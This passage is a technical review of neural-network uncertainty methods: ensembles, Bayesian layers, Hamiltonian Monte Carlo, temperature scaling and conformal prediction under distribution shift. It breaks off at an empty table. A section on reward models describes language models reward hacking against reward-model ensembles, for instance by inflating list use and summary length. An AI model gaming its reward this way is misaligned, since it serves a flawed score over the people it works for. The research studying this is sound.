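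Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Larger groups had lower mutual information on images of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those images fell slowly as group size increased.

Something similar happens when the networks get wider. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and widened their layers. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing. The AUROC for detecting clothing nevertheless rose slightly, so mutual information ranked the inputs at least as well as before. But a threshold chosen for a small model could miss many unfamiliar inputs if it were reused for a larger one. Kirsch also cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath, however, in which detection became significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

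One possible explanation is that a wide network behaves like many small networks averaged together. To test this, Kirsch took one wide network and learned ten selections of its weights, each of which could classify digits by itself. Together, the selections recovered most of the mutual information of a real ensemble. But their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's, so more disagreement did not mean better detection. Kirsch considers these results consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

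### Reward models

A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As training proceeds, the language model's answers drift away from the ones people compared, and it may learn to produce answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. This is called reward hacking.

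An ensemble can help if its members make different mistakes. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a language model trained on the average score quickly finds answers that some members overrate but others don't. A common remedy is to subtract the spread of the members' scores from their average. If the two rows in the first table were scores for two answers, the second answer would have the higher average (2.2 against 2.0), but the first would score higher after the subtraction (1.94 against 0.94). The subtraction improves the result if only some members overrate the second answer, but makes it worse if the first is a bad answer that all five overrate.

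Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied both kinds of error. At each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they fine-tuned each of these five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest had 3 billion parameters.

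The 25 models were almost equally accurate on answers like those in their training data. On new answers they often disagreed, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time.

The researchers then built ensembles of five and used them to select the best of several summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the original language model.

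| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining also gave the best results when the researchers trained the language model on the scores. How they combined the scores made little difference, and a plain average was usually the best method or close to it.

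Some reward hacking remained even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. In the human comparison data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list form. After training against the ensemble, the assistant gave about 50% of its answers as lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual members produced the same tendencies, so disagreement among the members did not reveal the problem.

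Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles in 2023, but they used synthetic preference labels rather than human ones.

Shared pretraining may also explain an earlier failure. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors, and that using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. They attributed this partly to having fine-tuned every member from the same language model. The designs that *UMM-RM* (2025) lists for saving computation, such as one network with several output layers, share even more, which probably makes the members more alike.

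*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this account with a theorem. As the ensemble grows, a language model trained on the members' average score approaches the model that training on the true reward would produce, provided the members' errors are unbiased. If the members share a bias, the language model instead approaches what training on the biased average would produce, so adding members can't remove an error they all make.

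Eisenstein and colleagues warn that epinets may fail in the same way, because they are not distance-aware either. They recommend studying methods that explicitly represent how far an answer is from the human comparison data.

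## What do Bayesian layers add?

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over its weights w and uses the training data to update it to a posterior:

posterior probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × probability of the training labels given w

Predictions then average over that posterior:

p(y | x, data) = average of p(y | x, w) over weights w drawn from the posterior

Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, with equal prior probability. A gives the training labels a probability of 0.02 and B gives them 0.01, so the posterior probabilities of A and B are 2/3 and 1/3. If A gives "dog" a probability of 90% for a new photograph and B gives it 30%, the average weighted by these posterior probabilities is 70%. Standard training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) keeps only the most probable setting, A, so the model predicts 90%.

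A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can compute the average exactly. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) sorts the approximations into two families. Methods in the first draw samples from the posterior, and methods in the second use optimization to fit a simpler distribution to it.

### What each approximation costs

Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, fits a separate normal distribution to each weight. It stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, draws the weight as μ + σε with fresh random noise ε, and tunes μ and σ with the usual variational loss. This doubles the number of trained values, and each draw needs its own pass through the network.

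Treating the weights as independent also makes the distribution too narrow. For example, a model might have output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a Normal(0, 1) prior on each weight, and one observation at the input (1, 1) with a noise variance of 0.01. The observation nearly fixes the sum of the weights, but one can still rise if the other falls. Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71 in the exact posterior, but only 0.10 in the best variational fit with independent weights.

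Dropout sampling is easier to set up. Dropout switches off random units during training, and engineers normally turn it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, so that repeated passes give different answers, and interpreted the result as approximate Bayesian averaging. Training requires no extra computation, but drawing 30 samples takes 30 passes through the network.

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, records the network's weights at intervals late in training and fits a normal distribution to them. It needs enough memory for several copies of the network, and each prediction takes one forward pass for every set of weights drawn from the distribution.

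The Laplace approximation, which SNGP uses for its output layer, works on any trained network. It estimates the covariance of the weights from the curvature of the loss, so weights that the data constrain tightly get low variance. For ten million weights, the full covariance matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries, so whole-network versions simplify the matrix, while last-layer versions treat only the output weights as random.

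Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is much more faithful but requires far more computation. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior and records the particle's position from time to time. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They intended HMC as a reference for evaluating other methods, not for practical use. Judged against HMC, the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to the true Bayesian average than those of standard variational inference.

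### Is one Bayesian layer enough?

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a normal distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below 1 far from the data. Their proof covers two classes and uses the probit approximation, the same correction that SNGP applies to its logits. For a logit with mean m and variance v, it gives a probability of

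sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) ), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Along a ray away from the data, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in proportion to the distance α. The last layer is linear in those features, so the logit's mean and standard deviation also grow in proportion to α. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and so does the confidence. The table sets m = α and varies the standard deviation.

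| Distance α | Single set of weights | Std. dev. α/3 | Std. dev. α | Std. dev. 3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.987 | 0.829 | 0.630 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.992 | 0.831 | 0.630 |

Because the mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate, confidence levels off at about 0.83, well above the 0.5 that would indicate ignorance.

The general bound is sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. If ‖μ‖ is 5 and λ is 0.01, the bound differs from 1 only in the 35th decimal place. So the theorem rules out a confidence of exactly 1 in the limit, but whether the limit is useful depends on the weights' covariance.

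A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width to give high confidence on held-out images and low confidence on random noise, so their method had some exposure to outliers. The table shows results for ten-class networks, and "noise" means random images multiplied by 2,000.

| Test | Plain network | Last-layer Laplace | Whole-network Laplace |
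|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, own test images, confidence | 97.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 network, house numbers, confidence | 62.5% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 network, house numbers, AUROC | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 network, noise, confidence | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| Digit network, noise, confidence | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| Time to predict the CIFAR-10 test set | 1.2 s | 1.7 s | 151 s |

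On the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer version almost eliminated confidence on the noise and added half a second. It had no effect on the digit network, which is consistent with the weakness of the bound. Neither version changed the detection of house numbers much, because confidence fell on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The probit formula leaves the decision boundary between two classes unchanged, so accuracy doesn't fall.

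### Why weight priors say little about unfamiliar inputs

Training data narrow the posterior only for combinations of weights that affect predictions on those data. Away from the data, the prior and the architecture determine how the network behaves, and the usual independent normal priors were not chosen with that behavior in mind.

The choice of weight prior matters little on familiar data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried three families of prior on a network that classifies film reviews, and accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. Changing the width of a normal prior also had little effect over a broad range. They suggest that with a wide prior, nearly every sampled network is very confident, but the average can still be well calibrated because the networks' predictions conflict. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the weight prior.

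Noise contrastive priors avoid the problem by specifying outputs instead of weights. Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, keep a prior on the weights but let its width depend on the input:

prior for each weight at input x = Normal(0, (σ₀ + c · d(x))²)

Here d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training example, measured in the network's own features, and c is a positive constant tuned after training to give the desired uncertainty away from the data. On the training inputs d is zero, so the ordinary posterior still applies and the network does not have to be retrained.

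For a new input, the method reweights samples it has already drawn from that posterior by the ratio of the wide prior to the ordinary one. If σ₀ = 1 and c · d(x) = 1, a sample whose squared weights sum to 4 counts about three times as much as one whose squared weights sum to 1. Samples with large weights tend to give more extreme and more varied outputs, which should produce the extra uncertainty.

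Reweighting can work poorly in large networks. If the two totals differed by 100 instead of 3, one sample would count about 10¹⁶ times as much as the other, and the average would depend almost entirely on one network. Feature collapse is also a risk, because the method measures distance between features.

### When accurate averaging does worse than a plain network

HMC let researchers test Bayesian averaging itself rather than a substitute that takes less compute. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found it more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on familiar images and film reviews. It also detected novelty better than the ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, though a specialized detector reached 0.991. But on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, it came last of five methods. When the corruption was strong, even a single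 ordinary network was more accurate.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why Bayesian neural networks can be less accurate than ordinary ones when the test data differ from the training data. The most striking example is a residual network tested on pixelated images. The Bayesian version was over 5 points more accurate than the plain network on clean images, but at the strongest pixelation, where people could still recognize the objects, it got 44% right and the plain network got 69%.

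They then trained smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and compared HMC with a plain network and an ensemble of ten. On digits with simulated fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. When they tested the digit networks on house numbers, the Bayesian convolutional network trailed the plain one by almost 20 points. Rotating or stretching the digits reduced accuracy much less.

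At the highest strength of pixelation and of one kind of noise, the Bayesian network had a worse log score and a worse calibration error than the plain network, as well as lower accuracy. It therefore did worse even if a Bayesian network only needs to be unsure about corrupted images, rather than classify them correctly.

### Weights that never left their prior

In pictures of handwritten digits, the corners are black. A corner pixel is therefore 0 in every training image, and a weight that multiplies it has no effect on the training predictions. Because the data give no information about that weight, its posterior is identical to its prior. HMC samples the weight at random from that prior, while weight decay in a plain network pulls it to zero.

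Adding noise to the test images brightens the corner pixels. These pixels have no effect on the plain network's output, but each sampled Bayesian network multiplies them by random weights.

Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the effect, because the network isn't linear. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives 0 from the rest of the image, a corner pixel has the value 3, and its weight is drawn from Normal(0, 1). The pixel's contribution averages zero before the ReLU, but the ReLU sets negative values to 0, so the unit's average output rises from 0 to 1.2. In a model that is linear in its weights, the contributions would cancel and the average prediction wouldn't change.

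Black pixels are only the simplest case. If two neighboring pixels are equal in every training image, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, since

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

and the last term is zero throughout training. Noise makes the pixels differ, and the unconstrained difference starts to matter. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any exact linear relation among the inputs, and in convolutional layers with any such relation within small patches of the image. Noise breaks these relations. Rotation and stretching mostly preserve them, which matches the pattern of failures.

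They tested the mechanism directly by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The plain network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian one was not. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. If this explanation is right, the Bayesian network should also have trouble with very small datasets, which leave many directions unexplored. With 50 training digits, it reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the plain network. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

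Cruder methods mostly avoid this problem. Deep ensembles average several plain networks, and if training includes weight decay, these weights end up near zero in each network. Without weight decay, they stay at their random starting values. SWAG and dropout also stay close to ordinary training. The earlier example with two weights suggests how variational inference can benefit from its own inaccuracy. The exact posterior gives w₁ − w₂ a variance of 2, but the independent approximation shrinks it to 0.02, so a difference between the two pixels does little harm.

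### Repairs

The obvious repair is a prior that expects no effect from directions that never vary. The EmpCov prior of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues draws the first layer's weights from

Normal(0, aΣ + eI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale and e is a tiny constant. In the example with two equal pixels, the difference between the weights now has a variance close to zero before training even starts. Heavier-tailed priors that ignored the inputs had not closed the gap.

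The EmpCov prior made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, especially on noisy images and on photographs from another collection. But the Bayesian CIFAR-10 network still did worse than a plain one when the contrast changed, and a convolutional digit network improved little without a second constraint. The prior also doesn't help when a misleading feature varies a lot in training. In one test, ten extra pixels revealed the label in the training images but not in the test images. A fully connected network's accuracy was 87.0% with EmpCov and 90.8% with the ordinary prior.

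When an input varies in a way that was absent from the training data, EmpCov keeps that variation from affecting the network's prediction, whereas a distance-aware prior makes the prediction less certain. Ignoring the variation is right if it is specks of noise on a photograph of a truck, but wrong if it means the object isn't a truck. The training data can't show whether a new variation will change what the object is, so the designer has to choose.

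Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, corrected the inputs and kept the prior unchanged. Their method, ShiftMatch, adjusts the features of a batch of corrupted test images in every layer until their averages and spatial correlations match those of the training images, which restores the relations that the corruption broke. Applied to the HMC samples from the earlier CIFAR-10 study, it improved accuracy on corrupted images by 24.6%, compared with 12.4% for ensembles, leaving the two about equally accurate. The larger gain for the Bayesian network is further evidence for the proposed mechanism. ShiftMatch didn't noticeably worsen detection of unfamiliar classes, but it needs a whole batch of images with similar corruption, which a system that receives one odd image at a time won't have.

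Another reply is to put the randomness in the hidden units instead of the weights. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, multiply the output of each hidden unit by a random number and learn a single value for each weight. A network has far fewer units than weights, so this adds little computation. The random factors disturb the features much as a corrupted input would, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. In a comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks, the one with more randomness had the better log score on clean images and at every strength of corruption.

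HMC may not have reached the true posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reexamined the three HMC runs on CIFAR-10 and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. Runs that had all converged should agree. The exact size of the damage is therefore uncertain, but 8% is much less than the 25-point gap on pixelated images. The proof about unconstrained weights also doesn't depend on the sampler.

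### Uncertainty that shrinks in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that networks with more weights had lower epistemic uncertainty, although they can fit the same data in more ways and so might be expected to have higher uncertainty. They trained networks of many widths on training sets of many sizes, using ensembles of ten and dropout with 30 draws, and measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information.

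On handwritten digits, uncertainty fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images had low measured uncertainty, though they should have been the least certain. Oddly, adding data also raised the uncertainty of an ensemble of residual networks when it had fewer than about a thousand training images.

The CIFAR-10 networks failed to detect house numbers as unfamiliar when a large network had little training data or a small network had a lot. In both cases the AUROC was below 0.5, so house numbers tended to get less uncertainty than familiar images. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since wider networks were more accurate. Large networks with plenty of data, the usual combination in practice, detected house numbers well.

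The experiments covered only ensembles and dropout, which approximate the posterior loosely, so they don't show that the true posterior collapses. A very wide Bayesian network with suitably scaled weights behaves like a Gaussian process, whose variance does not vanish away from the data. Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages many smaller ones, which would explain the shrinkage in ensembles without any change in the posterior. Anyone who relies on an ensemble or dropout still faces the same practical problem.

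Researchers are therefore still looking for better approximations that are practical to compute for large networks. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) used low-rank variational inference to train a fully Bayesian version of EfficientNet-B4, a mid-sized image network, on about 40,000 photographs of retinas. Methods of this kind typically write a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. At rank 10, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix then needs distributions over 20,000 values instead of the million that Bayes by Backprop would need. Bayesian adapters for language models rely on a similar reduction.

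In tests that included out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and noisy labels, the quality of the posterior approximation affected the results at least as much as the choice of uncertainty measure. Adding noise to the labels should not change measures of epistemic uncertainty. A measure derived from mutual information was less affected by the noise than mutual information itself when the whole network was Bayesian from the start, but both deteriorated when the network reused pretrained features. This is a reason for caution about adding a single Bayesian layer to a finished network. The layer can limit confidence far from the data, but it can't use information that the earlier layers have learned to ignore.

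## Can calibration after training do the same job?

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained network's probabilities without changing the network itself, using labeled examples held out from training. It takes much less computation than the methods described so far, and it works on networks trained by somebody else.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number, the temperature. It became the standard method after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 4 on each of 100 held-out photographs. It is 98% confident every time but gets only 88 right. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, which lowers the confidence to 88%.

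In practice the gaps vary, and the engineer searches for the T with the best average log score on the held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that there is a single best T as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, lowering T always improves the score, so the fit pushes confidence toward 100%. This can easily happen when the held-out set is small, and one remedy is to require that T be at least 1.

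Two older methods apply to problems with two classes. Platt scaling replaces the logit z with az + b and fits a and b to the held-out data. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose four equally large groups of cases have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their shares of positive cases are 50%, 70%, 60% and 80%. Isotonic regression merges the two middle groups and gives both a probability of 65%.

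Guo and colleagues compared these methods on images and text, using a multiclass version of isotonic regression. They also tried matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling that multiplies the logits by a matrix. The table shows the ECE.

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (110-layer network) | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
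| ImageNet (152-layer network) | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% | Did not converge |
| 200 bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| News articles, 20 categories | 8.0% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 9.1% |

Matrix scaling overfitted badly on CIFAR-100 because it had to fit 10,100 parameters for the 100 classes with only 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling did best on all four datasets.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence develops late in training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its log score on them by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, this phase lowered the test error from 29% to 27% but worsened the log score on test images. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer image classifiers and in fine-tuned language models. Its method keeps a copy of the network from when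 it was best calibrated and penalizes later predictions for differing from the copy's. This may make correction after training unnecessary, but the penalty applies only to training inputs, so it doesn't directly constrain predictions on unfamiliar ones.

### Does calibration change which cases look doubtful?

With two classes, confidence rises with the logit gap at any temperature, so if a hospital sends the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor, temperature scaling doesn't change which cases those are. Scaling can change the referrals if the hospital instead sends every case below 90% confidence. A case with a logit gap of 4 has 98% confidence before scaling and isn't referred, but a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 88%, so it goes to the doctor. Calibration makes the threshold meaningful, but it doesn't improve how well confidence separates the network's errors from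 its correct answers.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order of inputs by confidence. Suppose the top class's logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 10 for one input, and by 2 and 2 for another. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the first input's confidence from 0.73 to 0.62 and the second's from 0.79 to 0.58, so the second becomes the more doubtful one.

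How much this matters depends on the network. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) examined 84 ImageNet classifiers and measured selective prediction on a scale where 0 means the network ranks its errors perfectly and 1 means the ranking is random. The table shows one typical older network and one that was unusually bad at detecting its errors.

| Confidence measure | VGG16 | EfficientNet-V2-XL |
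|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax confidence | 0.184 | 0.440 |
| Temperature chosen for the log score | 0.185 | 0.351 |
| Temperature chosen for selective prediction | 0.184 | 0.196 |
| Largest logit after normalization | 0.202 | 0.169 |

On VGG16, temperature scaling made almost no difference. On EfficientNet-V2-XL it helped, but the temperature that gave the best log score was far from the one that best ranked predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. Cattelan and Silva found that networks with this problem tend to be underconfident, possibly because they were trained on softened labels. They conclude that calibration and selective prediction are distinct problems, and that improving one can harm the other.

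In the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, temperature scaling worsened the area under the accuracy-rejection curve on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914, while an ensemble reached 0.935. Temperature scaling did raise the AUROC for far-OOD images from 0.779 to 0.803, but the ensemble again did better, at 0.820. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling changed every result by less than 0.01.

### Inputs missing from the held-out data

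Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution. If the held-out set contains only cats and dogs, the best temperature depends only on cats and dogs. At a temperature of 2, the model's confidence on an airplane with a logit gap of 8 falls from 99.97% to 98%.

More held-out photographs of cats and dogs would not help. A more flexible formula would not help either if it uses only the logits, because it would give an airplane and a dog the same probabilities whenever their logits match. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe covariate shift, post-hoc calibration can even worsen the calibration of recent image classifiers.

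### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, returns a range or a set of answers instead of a probability. Suppose a model forecasts temperatures, and its errors on nine held-out days, in degrees and sorted by size, are

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5, 4.0

For 80% coverage, the rule is to take the error with rank 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 2.5. If the forecast for a new day is 15 degrees, the interval runs from 12.5 to 17.5.

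This works because, if the new day is like the others, its unknown error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks when added to the list. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the data from the ten days would be equally probable in any order. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but fails when nine summer days are followed by a winter day.

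For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the probability it gives the correct class. If the threshold from the held-out data is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives a photograph a 60% probability of dog and 40% of cat, the set contains both labels. If it gives a photograph of an airplane a 99% probability of dog, the set contains only "dog", which looks like a very certain answer.

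### Coverage is an average

A method with 90% coverage can fail almost completely on a small group. If it covers 94% of the cases in a group that makes up 95% of the data, and 14% of the cases in the remaining 5%, its overall coverage is

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90

The shortfall can also be spread over many inputs. Hofman and colleagues tested four conformal methods, with a coverage target of 90%, on images that many people had labeled. They checked whether the classes in each image's prediction set together accounted for at least 90% of the labels people gave that image. On microscope images of mouse bone, average coverage was about 90%, but only 74–79% of the images passed this check. On artificial pictures of colored shapes, 61–64% passed.

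Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) write in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that guaranteeing coverage for almost every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, is far too strong a demand. Calibration can set a separate threshold for each known group, but this requires labelled examples from that group, and the ranking rule needs at least nine for 90% coverage. There are no such examples for a kind of input that nobody anticipated.

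### Weighting the held-out examples

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the guarantee to covariate shift by giving each held-out example the weight

w(x) = density of x among the new inputs / density of x among the old inputs

Examples that resemble the new inputs then get more weight. Suppose the three largest errors in the earlier list came from winter days, and the model will now mostly face winter days. Those three errors each get a weight of 3, and the other six each get a weight of 1. A new winter day also has a weight of 3, which brings the total to 18. The interval must include errors whose weights add up to at least 80% of this total, or 14.4. The weights of the eight smallest errors add up to only 12, so the threshold moves up to the ninth error and the interval widens from ±2.5 to ±4.0 degrees.

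If the new day's own weight is above 3.75, the nine errors together make up less than 80% of the total weight, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. An infinite interval is a useful warning, since a high weight means that inputs like this one were rare in the old data, but the method can give this warning only if the weights are right.

The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. They created the shift by resampling the test data, so they knew the true weights. They averaged the results over 5,000 random splits.

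| Test data and method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary conformal | 90.2% |
| Shifted, ordinary conformal | 82.2% |
| Shifted, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires new inputs but no labels for them. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). One type of classifier sometimes returned p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

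Weighting also reduces the effective number of examples, which by a common rule of thumb is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the temperature example this is 225/33, so the nine days count as about seven. With fewer effective examples, coverage varied more from one split to the next.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the density ratio must be known exactly or approximated well. This is much harder for a photograph with thousands of pixel values than for the wing data, which have only five input variables. New inputs must also lie within the range of the old ones. If the old data are images of cats and dogs, with nothing like an airplane, the ratio for an airplane has a zero denominator, and reweighting the old images cannot make up for the missing examples.

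Other kinds of shift need other weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers weights for changes in how common each label is, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses weights for shifts that depend on the training data, as when a model helps choose the next inputs. It can be hard to know which kind of shift has occurred. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade answers, cautions that a failure of weighting does not prove that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, because the estimated weights may be poor.

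### Recalibrating for a shift

Temperature scaling can use the same weights. CPCS and TransCal, two methods from 2020, estimate the weights for the held-out images and then choose the temperature that minimizes a weighted calibration error. Both methods need access to the network's internal features and must be rerun for every new type of shift.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, avoid density ratios by deliberately corrupting the held-out images. Because they know the labels, they can fit a temperature at each strength of corruption. Given a batch of unlabelled new images, their first method finds the corrupted set on which the network's average confidence is closest to its average on the batch, and uses that set's temperature. In one example, the new images were warped and the held-out ones were pixelated at increasing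 strengths. The temperature from the set with the closest average confidence gave the lowest calibration error, even though the two kinds of corruption differed.

Their second method pools all the corrupted sets and fits a single temperature to them, so it needs no new images. They report that both methods outperformed comparable ones on corrupted images, sketches, newly collected photographs, and shifts from synthetic to real images.

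The first method assumes that equal average confidence means equal accuracy. Suppose the network averages 80% confidence and 60% accuracy on one corrupted set. If a new batch also has an average confidence of 80%, the method lowers it to about 60%. This may be right for trucks in fog, but a cat-or-dog classifier has zero accuracy on a batch of airplanes, so 60% is still too high.

Energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, gives each input its own temperature. As *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) explains, the temperature depends on the energy of the logits:

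energy = −log( sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k )

Unlike softmax, energy changes when the same amount is added to every logit, so it is −8.7 for logits of (8, 8) and 7.3 for (−8, −8). The method needs unrelated images in addition to the usual held-out data, so the designer has to choose outliers, as in outlier exposure.

| Method | Data needed besides labelled held-out examples | Main assumption |
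|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, ordinary conformal | None | New inputs are like the held-out ones |
| Weighted conformal, CPCS, TransCal | Unlabelled new inputs | Only the inputs have changed, and the old data cover the new range |
| Matching to a corrupted set | Unlabelled new inputs | Equal average confidence means equal accuracy |
| Pooling corrupted sets | None | The real shift resembles the artificial corruption |
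| Energy-based calibration | Unrelated images | Energy changes in a similar way under the real shift |

Some newer methods adjust the temperature according to the density of the features around an input. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) notes that such additions often require more computation or further assumptions. These methods also make the distinction between calibration and distance awareness less clear, since DDU uses feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs.

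### Combining calibration with built-in uncertainty

A conformal method can also scale its intervals by the model's uncertainty. It divides each held-out error by the uncertainty the model reported for that input and finds the threshold for these ratios. If the threshold is 2, an input with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets an interval of ±1, and one with an uncertainty of 3 gets ±6.

*A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Yu, Ho and Wang, 2025) combines the two approaches in networks that solve physical equations. It uses conformal prediction to build intervals from each of five uncertainty estimates, including distance to the nearest training points, dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The calibrated intervals were consistently more reliable than the raw estimates. The coverage guarantee still applies only to inputs like the held-out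 ones used for calibration. Beyond them, an interval widens only if the underlying estimate rises.

Temperature scaling alone may be enough to make the probabilities usable if a system's inputs will stay close to its held-out data. If unfamiliar inputs are likely, the network also needs a signal that responds to them, which calibration can then put on a useful scale. In SNGP, for example, the Gaussian process determines which inputs get more variance, and held-out data set only the scale.

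## Which uncertainty signals hold up when the data shift?

Many of the results so far come from the researchers who proposed the method, and they chose the network, the datasets and the competing methods. SNGP's lead over a standard network, for example, shrank or disappeared when other teams tested it. A fairer test is for one team to train all the methods on the same data and then change the inputs.

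### Corrupted images, new topics and scrambled categories

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in 2019. They compared a standard network, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, dropout sampling, variational inference, and versions of dropout sampling and variational inference in which only the final layer is random. They applied 16 distortions at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, producing 80 corrupted copies of each.

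The table shows the calibration error (ECE) on those copies and on shifted advertising data. Each pair of figures gives the lower and upper quartiles of the error across the copies.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
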